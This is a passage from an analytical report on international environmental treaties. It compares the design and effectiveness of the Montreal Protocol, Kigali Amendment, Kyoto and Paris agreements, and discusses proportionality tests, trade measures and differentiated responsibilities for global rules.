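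A larger concern is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the ingredients from which factories make other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and emissions reached 3.6% of production, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*, which summarises their study. With use about 2.6 times its 2000 level and leakage about seven times the assumed rate, emissions are roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped.

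Reimann and colleagues calculate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimated that ending them would bring forward the chemical recovery there by almost four years. Much of the leakage appears avoidable, since plants in the European Union reported losing only about 0.04% of their feedstocks in 2023. But the EU handles less than 5% of the world's feedstocks, so its low losses do little to reduce global emissions. Members postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

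Other sources also remain outside the limits. The 2022 assessment estimates that ending the permitted use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods would bring recovery forward by another two years. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, is more divisive. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the treaty's experts for more information about it, then immediately withdrew the proposal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates still had a heated debate, in which some argued that the gas was outside the treaty's scope. Limits on nitrous oxide would reach millions of farms, far more producers than the small number of chemical companies that made CFCs.

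### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members meeting in Kigali agreed to reduce them. Industrial countries are to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, have until 2045 to cut them by 80%, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut them by 85%. The negotiators again gave poorer countries more time, and the same fund pays for their conversion.

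Because HFCs were not on the treaty's list, this change required an amendment. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Restrictions on HFC trade with countries that stay out do not begin until 2033, so most members joined before the restrictions could affect them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties met their first targets. The later cuts will be harder to make because demand for air conditioning is growing fast.

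The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's higher figure of up to 1°C also includes the warming avoided by more efficient cooling equipment. Both figures are relative to a future in which HFC use keeps growing, not to today's temperature.

The treaty's fund may run short of money. The treaty's technical experts estimated that it needs between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reports. Members agreed on $695 million, about 41% to 57% of the estimate. The secretariat calls the sum adequate. Of the $695 million, $335 million is unspent money from earlier years, which suggests that projects have been moving more slowly than planned. If they speed up, the shortfall could give developing countries a reason to miss their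 targets.

Reporting is uncertain too. HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, is mostly an unwanted by-product of making another chemical, and air measurements show more of it than countries' reports account for. In November the members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for further analysis, a weaker response than the one that followed the discovery of unexpected CFC-11 emissions.

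### Did the treaty change what countries did?

Sunstein attributes the treaty's success largely to American self-interest. Barrett draws similar conclusions but, as Sunstein acknowledges, puts more weight on enforcement and preventing leakage. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits consumer boycotts and companies as well as governments. These explanations fit some countries better than others.

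The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs alone, so it had reason to cut its own emissions even without a treaty. The treaty's effect on Western Europe is harder to judge. Its governments accepted a 50% cut after asking for a freeze, and three years later they accepted a complete phase-out. But between those two decisions, in March 1988, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some European governments would probably have acted on that news without a treaty, although perhaps more slowly and with more exceptions.

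The case that the protocol had a real effect is strongest in developing countries. India and China stayed out until donors offered to pay. They may have been holding out partly for money to do what they would have done anyway, but the illegal foam factories show that some Chinese companies still found CFC-11 cheaper a quarter of a century later. Without a ban and someone to enforce it, more of them would presumably have used it.

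Governments nearly eliminated most uses of these chemicals by limiting them, but they exempted feedstocks, whose use more than doubled. The comparison is rough, because demand for products made from feedstocks has grown and governments exempted feedstocks because they believed little would escape. Still, if countries had simply been doing what they wanted, more of them would probably have tightened control of feedstocks on their own once the leaks became known.

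## Choose a design when national interests diverge: Kyoto and Paris

Ten years after the Montreal Protocol, governments met in Kyoto to limit greenhouse gases. They again set binding limits for rich countries first, but left out two provisions that had helped bring every CFC producer into the ozone treaty. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, not even delayed ones, and did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

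The industrial countries on the treaty's list had to cut their combined emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. According to Sunstein, the European Union was to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Australia, Iceland and Norway could emit more than they had in 1990. A country could also meet its target by buying unused allowances from another country on the list, or by paying for cuts in developing countries.

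The Paris Agreement of 2015 has nearly the opposite design. Almost every country takes part, and each must submit a new pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. But each government decides what to promise, and the agreement does not oblige it to keep the promise.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has limits | All countries, developing ones later | Industrial countries only | Nearly all countries make pledges |
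| Who sets them | All members together | All members together | Each government for itself |
| If a country misses its target | Financial help, sometimes limits on its trade | It must make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period | No penalty |
| If a country stays out | Trade restrictions | Nothing | Nothing |

Paris is a broad agreement without enforcement. Kyoto was narrow, and its commitments were deep only compared with those made under Paris. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions by about a third. Sunstein notes that many countries promised little beyond what economic change had already achieved, and that the United States faced the most expensive cuts.

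### What Kyoto was worth to the United States

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or that lacked commitments for developing countries "within the same compliance period". Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

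The estimates below, in billions of 1990 dollars, help explain why. Sunstein draws them mainly from *Warming the World* (2000), by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| United States, if it complies alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| World | 96 | 338 | −242 |
| World, counting permits that Eastern Europe could sell | 96 | 217 | about −120 |

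The benefits were small because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It let emissions from China and India grow freely and returned rich countries' emissions to just below their 1990 level. The zero in the second row is Sunstein's rough assumption. It can't be quite right, because the United States had the largest cuts to make, so some of the $12 billion must have come from its own action. But the true figure could not be large enough to change the result.

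By these numbers, the United States would have lost $313 billion even if everyone else had kept their promises, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma.

Critics disputed the estimates. The estimated benefits depend on the discount rate and the weight given to a possible catastrophe, which Nordhaus and Boyer thought could cost the United States and China 22.1% of their output each. The economist William Cline calculated that Kyoto's worldwide benefits exceeded its costs. In responses published with a shorter version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw called cost-benefit analysis unreliable for such problems and suggested that governments also act for other reasons, while Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan argued that Americans might accept climate policy more readily as insurance against catastrophe.

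These objections matter more for the world's balance of costs and benefits than for that of the United States. The world would have broken even had the benefits been 3.5 times as large, or 2.3 times with the Eastern European permits included, which is well within the range of disagreement among economists. The United States would have needed benefits 27 times as large, and even Bilal and Känzig's estimate of American climate damage, the highest discussed so far, is only about ten times the conventional one.

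The treaty would have cost much less if companies could have bought emissions cuts anywhere in the world. Sunstein reports that the American cost would have fallen from $325 billion to $91 billion and the world's from $217 billion to $59 billion. With benefits still at $96 billion, the world would have had a net gain of $37 billion. The United States would still have had a net loss of $79 billion, while all other countries together would have gained $116 billion. In theory, they could have paid the United States to join and still come out ahead. But this would have meant asking countries such as India to compensate the largest emitter of the time, the reverse of the payments that brought India into the ozone treaty.

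Montreal's original 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, but its members soon tightened it. Kyoto's members did not do the same, which weakens the defense that Kyoto was only a first step. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment that set those targets took legal effect only on the period's last day. Kyoto's most durable result was probably the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 as a way to meet the Kyoto target and continued after that target expired.

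### How much Kyoto reduced emissions

Sunstein expected numerous countries to miss their Kyoto targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, though nine did so only by buying allowances or credits. Together, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed. But factory closures in former communist countries and the 2008 financial crisis explain much of that margin, so compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed anything.

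To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without targets. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) does this for 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Governments that accepted targets may have been planning to cut emissions anyway, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To reduce this problem, the paper uses membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a government's general willingness to join treaties, assuming that the court itself has no effect on emissions.

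Aichele and Felbermayr found that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint. The footprint counts the emissions from making everything a country consumes, so it adds the emissions embodied in imports and subtracts those embodied in exports. If a country emits 100 units at home, imports goods whose production emitted 20 and exports goods whose production emitted 10, its footprint is 110. If it then cuts domestic emissions to 93 but the emissions embodied in its imports rise to 27, its footprint is still 110 and total emissions have not fallen.

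This result would mean that practically the whole cut leaked. There are reasons to doubt that leakage was so high, because the data end before the target period began and cover the years when China joined the World Trade Organization and its exports of carbon-heavy goods boomed. Countries without Kyoto targets bought those goods too, so the comparison removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr examined trade between pairs of countries and found that targets raised the emissions embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. If the country in the example bought all its imports from such countries, the emissions embodied in them would rise by 1.6 units against a cut of 7, or leakage of about 23%.

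Other researchers compared each country that had a target with a weighted mixture of countries that did not, whose combined emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (Nada Maamoun, 2019) again found a reduction of about 7%. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler, 2017) used a similar method and found very little evidence of any reduction. Most rich countries had targets, so a country like Germany had few good matches, and the estimated reduction depends heavily on which countries go into the mixture.

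Even a 7% cut, the favourable estimate, would have lowered the world's carbon dioxide emissions by less than 2%, because the countries that kept their targets produced about a quarter of the total. World emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

### Too little to gain, or no penalty for leaving

Sunstein's explanation for such weak cooperation is that the most important governments saw little to gain. He cites Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of what 2.5°C of warming would cost each economy:

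| Country or region | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| India | 4.93% |
| Africa | 3.91% |
| Western Europe | 2.83% |
| United States | 0.45% |
| China | 0.22% |
| Russia | gain of 0.65% |

The damage estimates alone predict rather little about how countries responded to Kyoto. They fit Western Europe, which supported the treaty, and the United States and China, which resisted limits on themselves. But India, with the most to lose from warming, also refused limits, and Russia, which expected to benefit from warming, ratified the treaty and so brought it into force in 2005. Costs and payments explain both decisions. India was poor and would have received only part of the benefit of its own cuts, while Russia had spare allowances to sell.

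California is a harder case for Sunstein's explanation. In 2006 it passed a law to return its emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. He calls this a puzzle because the state would bear significant costs and have practically no effect on the climate by itself.

Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its emissions target could postpone the 30% penalty by missing the next target too, negotiate a looser target, or leave. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty.

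Barrett's theory predicts that countries will keep promises that cost them little, so compliance by the remaining 36 countries is consistent with it. Paris gives the theory stronger support. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. After ten years of renewing their pledges, governments have promised hardly more for the near term than they are already doing.

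*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on enforcement. It collected 224 studies of treaties in every field and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties on the environment, human rights and security more effective.

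This supports Barrett, with two reservations. First, governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they accept penalties most readily where they already expect to gain, as in trade. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may therefore come from the kind of problem these treaties address. Second, such studies usually compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. If every country joins, as happened with Montreal, there are no non-members to compare, and a real success can be hard to detect.

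Kyoto and Paris lack serious penalties partly because of the low gains that Sunstein describes. Governments wrote the rules, and those that expected to lose from deep cuts had no reason to make such cuts binding.

### Conflict within countries

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that free-riding is the wrong explanation. If governments held back mainly because they feared that others would exploit their efforts, they would cut emissions less when others defect and more when a treaty restrains others. Aklin and Mildenberger find little sign of this. Other countries went ahead with Kyoto after the United States rejected it, and governments have adopted climate policies with and without a treaty in force. They think policy results from the struggle inside each country between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers,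 and those who would benefit.

In Australia, for example, one government introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and its successor abolished it two years later. Nothing that other countries did in those two years explains the reversal. American policy also changes with the party in power, although the country's exposure to warming does not. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the US government was absent from last month's climate conference in Turkey, while American lawmakers, governors and former officials filled the venues and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement.

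But Aklin and Mildenberger's test is weaker than it looks. In the simple model of a climate coalition, a country outside any agreement cuts one unit whatever the others do. A free-rider in that model therefore does not react to other countries' defection either. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

Domestic conflict explains well why a country acts in one year and retreats in another. It explains less well why even governments friendly to climate policy stop far short of what would be best for the world, which free-riding predicts. Sunstein's explanation is hard to separate from either, because a change of government can alter the perceived gain. The first Trump administration, for example, counted only harm within the United States, and so valued a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide at a few dollars instead of the roughly $50 its predecessor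 had used.

In *The Problem of Shared Irresponsibility in International Climate Law*, Cole (2015) also challenges the prisoner's dilemma model. He thinks climate change is closer to an assurance game, the kind of coordination game that Barrett saw in smallpox eradication. Suppose each of two countries can clean up at a cost of $8 billion. If only one does, each country gets a benefit worth $1 billion, but if both do, each gets $10 billion. When one country cleans up, the other therefore gains $2 billion by joining in and only $1 billion by free-riding, so both will act if they trust each other. If they don't, neither will.

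The assurance-game view is more hopeful, because governments could then succeed by building confidence, without penalties. But it holds only if the last contributions are worth much more than the first, as they are near a known threshold. Cole himself says the payoffs are uncertain, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments an uncertain threshold brought free-riding back. The estimates for Kyoto do not fit an assurance game either, because the United States expected to lose even if every country cooperated.

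### Reliance on a single global bargain

Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources, thought that governments had put too much faith in a single worldwide treaty. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she recommends action by many authorities at different levels, from cities to groups of states. This approach is called polycentric because it has many centres of decision. Cutting emissions often brings local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, even if the rest of the world does not act. Smaller groups also find it easier to build trust and learn from one another's mistakes. Ostrom accepts that local action can shift emissions elsewhere, and that some participants will claim cuts they have not made.

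The political scientist David Victor makes a related criticism in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). A few countries produce most emissions, but the UN talks give every country a say on everything. He would begin with the largest emitters, each offering policies on condition that the others do the same. More countries would join later, as they did with trade agreements.

Countries in the UN climate talks have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by majority vote. At COP31, the need for consensus let opposing countries block each other. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the main text, the "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for an advocacy group that supports developing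 countries, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* for insisting on language that they say more than 100 developing countries did not support.

The conference also failed to agree on its programme for cutting emissions, on guidance for future pledges, and on how the talks should make decisions. It settled 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Under one of them, a fund that helps countries adapt to warming moves from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement.

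Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries adopted a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035, and growing groups of countries backed plans for moving away from fossil fuels. Willing countries can therefore go further together even when a conference is blocked. But countries face no penalty for missing the electricity goal, and electrification reduces emissions only where the electricity is clean. Ostrom and Victor explain persuasively what goes wrong in a single global negotiation, but there is much less evidence that their alternatives can achieve deep cuts. No group of large emitters has yet made the conditional bargain that Victor recommends, and climate clubs and the EU's border charge are still largely untested.

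### The American withdrawal and the latest projections

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). It is also leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiated both Kyoto and Paris. President Trump ordered that withdrawal on 7 January, along with departures from dozens of other organisations and treaties (WRI, *STATEMENT*, 2026). The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country has announced that it will leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

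Climate Action Tracker calculates that removing the American pledges adds 0.06–0.07°C to the warming expected by 2100 if countries keep all their promises. The estimate includes only the extra American emissions, not any effect on other governments, which could be larger.

The newest projections of warming by 2100 come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in October and Climate Action Tracker in November. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports the UNEP figures.

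| If governments | Climate Action Tracker | UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |
| Also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also keep binding long-term pledges | 2.1°C | – |
| Do everything they have announced | 1.9°C | – |

The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two groups' estimates. For current policies, Climate Action Tracker's range is 2.2°C to 3.4°C. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) explains that the group's central figure rose from 2.6°C last year, returning to its level of 2021 to 2024. The rise shows that the outlook has stopped improving, but not that policies have weakened overall, because the group attributes it mostly to better data. UNEP's estimate for current policies is unchanged from its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), after a fall from 3.1°C the year before.

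The lower figures depend on promises for the middle of the century, which today's governments will mostly not be in office to keep.

### Whether near-universal membership is a solution

Governments' pledges under the Paris Agreement are too small to prevent the harm. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the new pledges would reduce emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if governments keep them in full, but a good chance of staying below 2°C requires a cut of 24%. To return to 1.5°C by 2100, after a temporary overshoot, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% and later remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

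The agreement may still have reduced the harm. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP projected 3–3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the agreement in 2015, and world emissions have since grown by 0.8% a year, down from 1.7% before. But solar and wind power also spread faster than in even the most optimistic forecasts. Some of that growth came from policies that governments adopted to meet their pledges, and some would have happened anyway because the equipment became cheap. Almost every country is in the agreement, so there is no good comparison group for measuring how much was due to each.

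A weak treaty can also be worth having if its members can strengthen it, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. The Paris Agreement relies on pressure from voters and other governments to make each country's new pledge stronger than its last. About two-thirds of countries have submitted pledges in the latest round, but these have not changed Climate Action Tracker's warming projection for the 2030 and 2035 targets. Governments are due to submit the next set of pledges in 2030, and UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

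## Judge whether binding every country is proportionate

Almost every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, yet the pledges made under it are too weak to prevent the harm from climate change. A worldwide rule can also impose heavy burdens on countries whose participation makes no difference. Both faults make a rule disproportionate. German courts developed the proportionality test in the nineteenth century to restrain the police, and judges in many countries now apply it to laws. They ask whether a measure can help achieve its aim (suitability), whether a less burdensome one would work as well (necessity), and whether the gain justifies the burden (balance). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice tested a draft agreement with Canada on sharing air passengers' data for necessity and proportionality. Governments can ask the same questions before they agree to a rule.

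### The three tests

A national ban fails the suitability test if it merely moves the activity abroad. Suppose a country bans a chemical of which its factories make 100 tonnes a year, and foreign factories respond by making 90 tonnes more. If they release 20% more gas for each tonne they make, the harm avoided is equivalent to:

100 − 90 × 1.2 = −8 tonnes

The ban has made the harm slightly worse. If the foreign factories were as clean as the domestic ones, the ban would have prevented the harm from 10 tonnes. That is enough to pass the suitability test, since a measure only has to help, but the country would have closed an industry for very little benefit. Banning sales of the chemical as well as production would keep imports from replacing it at home, though customers elsewhere could still switch to foreign suppliers. A government whose ban fails the suitability test should redesign the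 ban or look for partners before giving up.

A worldwide treaty is more likely to fail the necessity test. If five countries make 98% of a chemical, and the harm would end once output fell by 90%, an agreement among those five would be enough. The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 had only four members: the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada. They banned hunting seals at sea and shared the skins of seals killed on land, and the herds recovered.

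But a small group is enough only while other countries can't easily take over the activity. The four governments also closed their ports to ships hunting seals at sea and refused imports of the skins. The five chemical producers would need similar restrictions or would have to bring in every country that could build a factory.

The number of countries in a treaty is also a poor measure of its burden. A country that has never made the chemical gives up little by promising not to start, so a treaty with 190 members may be hardly more burdensome than one with five. The necessity test counts against universal membership mainly when every member has to do something expensive, such as replace equipment or inspect thousands of sites.

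Lawsuits by injured countries are a weak defence against global harms, even if they seem less burdensome than a treaty, as Stone (1990) explains in *The Global Warming Crisis, If There is One, and the Law*. In the Trail Smelter case, the United States won compensation for fumes that drifted across the border from a Canadian smelter. The source and the damage were plain, and Canada had agreed to the proceedings and paid only about $400,000. An island state suing over rising seas would have to show how much of the damage each country had caused, and a country facing a bill of billions has little reason to accept a court's authority. A treaty can restrict an activity before anybody can prove damage. Stone also doubted in 1990 that anyone had shown the planet to be warming. Later evidence has removed that doubt, but getting polluters into court is still a problem.

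The balance test compares the harm a rule prevents worldwide with the burden on each country. A rule can pass even if some countries lose by it. A factory owner who has to stop poisoning a river usually loses money, and the neighbours' health justifies the loss. A poor country that did little to cause a harm has a stronger complaint if the rule would leave its people without refrigerators or electricity. Governments can also apply the test to individual uses of a substance. The Montreal Protocol's members allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after banning most other uses, because a sudden ban would have endangered patients while doing little to protect the ozone layer.

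For slow harms, the result can depend on the discount rate. Stone imagines a flood that will cost an island $1 billion in 50 years. That damage counts as about $8.5 million today at a rate of 10% a year (Stone's figure of $900,000 is a slip), and $372 million at 2%. A rule that prevented the flood for $100 million today would be worth its cost at 2% but not at 10%.

### Matching authority to the scale of the problem

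Esty (2008), in *Breaking the Environmental Law Logjam*, defends the matching principle, which holds that the authority dealing with a problem should cover the same area as the problem. A town can decide how to use its land, a polluted river needs a regional authority, and a global harm needs some global rules. Officials tend to ignore costs that fall outside their area, so an authority that covers too small an area will protect the environment too little. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Sandler writes that an authority that covers too large an area taxes people who get no benefit and may provide more than is worth paying for.

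Esty combines the matching principle with subsidiarity, which means making each decision at the most local level that still accounts for everyone affected. Different parts of one problem can then belong at different levels. Scientists could study exposure to a pesticide once for the whole world, but each country would set its own limit on residues in food, because diets and attitudes to risk differ. Similarly, governments could agree on how much of a gas each country may emit and let each choose between taxes, permits and bans.

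Matching an authority's territory exactly to the area a problem affects is often not worthwhile. Almost every environmental problem has its own natural boundaries, and Esty accepts that a separate authority for each would be unworkable. He suggests two or three levels above the nation instead. Sandler adds that the United Nations can maintain peacekeeping forces more cheaply than each region could on its own. Sometimes no suitable authority exists, as with river blindness, a disease spread by flies that affected parts of Africa, Latin America and the Arabian peninsula. The drug company Merck, the World Health Organization, donors and the affected countries formed a partnership to distribute the treatment.

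The matching principle shows that a global harm needs a global view, but it doesn't show how many countries have to accept limits. If only five countries had been able to make CFCs, a treaty among those five could have protected everyone. Esty's argument is a good reason to give every affected country a say. The necessity test then helps decide which of them need to take on obligations.

### What governments may do about a country that refuses

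Even if a rule passes all three tests, a treaty cannot impose it on a country without that country's consent, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception, because its decisions on threats to peace bind all UN members. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But each of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the council cannot impose a rule on any of them.

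Customary law consists of practices that states generally follow because they accept them as law, and it can bind states that are not party to a treaty. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. They also owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* (2025). A country therefore doesn't escape every obligation by leaving a treaty. But the court's opinion is only advisory, and these duties require serious effort without specifying how much, so governments still need a treaty to agree on numbers.

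A government that wants to put pressure on a country outside an agreement usually uses trade restrictions. Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, discourages them from doing this alone. Measures against global environmental problems should "as far as possible, be based on an international consensus". The declaration isn't binding, and its wording allows governments to act when they can't reach a consensus.

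Two rulings by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, known as the Shrimp/Turtle rulings, show how much room there is. The United States had banned imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing endangered sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets unless the nets have an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban and won in 1998. According to the organisation's guide, *Understanding the WTO*, the United States lost because it had discriminated between members, not because it tried to protect the environment. It had given countries in the western hemisphere money, technical help and extra time to fit the hatches, but had not offered the same to the four Asian countries. It had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas without seriously trying to negotiate one with the four.

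The United States kept the ban but began to accept foreign programmes that protected turtles about as well as its own, even if they used other methods. It also opened talks with Asian countries. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude a treaty before it could restrict imports. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that the United States had to negotiate seriously and give all exporting countries comparable opportunities, but didn't have to reach an agreement. The judges wrote, in a passage reproduced by the policy institute IATP, that requiring a treaty would give any country in the talks "in effect, a veto".

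Malaysia reasonably worried that a powerful importer could offer talks on its own standard, wait for them to fail and then impose the standard anyway. The panel that heard the case before the appeal admitted that good faith is hard to judge, but it expected the United States to keep negotiating while the ban was in force. The rulings have carried less weight since December 2019, when the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments. Still, they suggest that the EU's border charge would be easier to defend than Nordhaus's uniform tariff, which would apply to every import, however cleanly it was made.

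A government can go further against a state that has broken international law. It may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, meant to make the other state comply. The UN's International Law Commission said in 2001 that countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force, so they could not justify an attack on another country's AI projects. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately when it diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own side after Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam scheme.

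Refusing to join a treaty is legal, so it cannot justify countermeasures. Failing to prevent serious harm to the climate might justify them, but lawyers disagree about whether a country that has not been specially injured may take them.

### Binding every country without burdening all equally

A worldwide rule can bind every state but require more of some than others. These differentiated obligations vary with each state's past contribution to the harm and its means. Lawyers call this "common but differentiated responsibilities". *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law* (Stone, 2004) describes it as giving some nations, usually the rich, a greater share of the burden. A treaty can set weaker limits for some members, give them more time, as the Montreal Protocol did, or pay part of their costs.

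Stone's examples show that unequal terms are common in diplomacy and don't always favour poorer countries. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A European law on large power plants and boilers required Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions to 70% below the 1980 level by 2003, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 79%.

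There is also a moral case. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration bases rich countries' responsibility on the pressure they put on the environment and on their money and technology. Roeben and Amakoromo explain in *Responsibility, Solidarity and their Connections in International law* that Stone reads this mainly as a demand that polluters pay, and considers it controversial only if it covers past pollution as well as present. The International Court of Justice advised that all members of the Paris Agreement must make pledges that together could meet the temperature goal, and that the standard for each depends on its past emissions as well as its level of development and circumstances.

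In *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, Cullet quotes and answers Stone's objection to some forms of differentiation. Stone asks why, even if the rich owe the poor a great deal, the poor should be exempt from environmental rules when the rich could give more aid instead. An exemption can leave the cheapest cuts unmade. Suppose the world needs 10 units of cuts, which cost $20 each in a rich country and $8 each in a poor one. If a treaty exempts the poor country, the rich country spends $200. If it binds both and the rich country pays for cuts in the poor one, the rich country spends $80. It could then give the poor country another $50, and both would be better off than under the exemption. Amy Sinden points out in *Allocating the Costs of the Climate Crisis* that economic theory can identify who should cut but not who should pay.

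Cullet replies that most of the world's countries need to see international law as legitimate, and that they will not see formally equal rules that way while countries are so unequal. Cullet also thinks that strong environmental treaties depend on treating countries differently. A poor country also has reason to prefer an exemption to aid, because it can rely on the exemption more. Cullet notes that rich countries have largely failed to keep their promises to share technology. The ozone treaty's combination of a limit for every country, extra time and a fund with agreed rules seems the best answer to Stone, because the payments were part of the agreement.

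Exemptions are also hard to end. The World Trade Organization's rules on patents and copyright gave the poorest countries until 2006 to comply, but members have since extended the deadline to 2013, then 2021, then 2034. Stone observes that Kyoto set no targets for Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or Singapore, though it did for Greece and Portugal, which were poorer. Pauw, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Different Perspectives on Differentiated Responsibilities*, find that sorting countries into two groups made the 1992 climate convention possible but then obstructed its replacement, as emissions from large developing countries rose sharply. They propose moving a country into a stricter group once measurable indicators of its development, emissions and capacity pass certain levels, so that obligations stay in line with the reasons for varying them.

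### The case against universal rules

Universal agreement takes time. At a climate conference in 2002, Samoa's representative complained of endless meetings in which one side said it could not act alone and the other said it could not accept obligations. The delay can do more harm than the extra members would prevent. Suppose a coalition could cut annual emissions by 10 units from today, while a universal treaty would cut them by 20 but take ten years to negotiate. After 20 years, each would have prevented 200 units. If the danger is less than 20 years away, the coalition does more good. Governments can also start with the coalition and keep negotiating, as long as outsiders don't treat the early cuts as a reason to wait.

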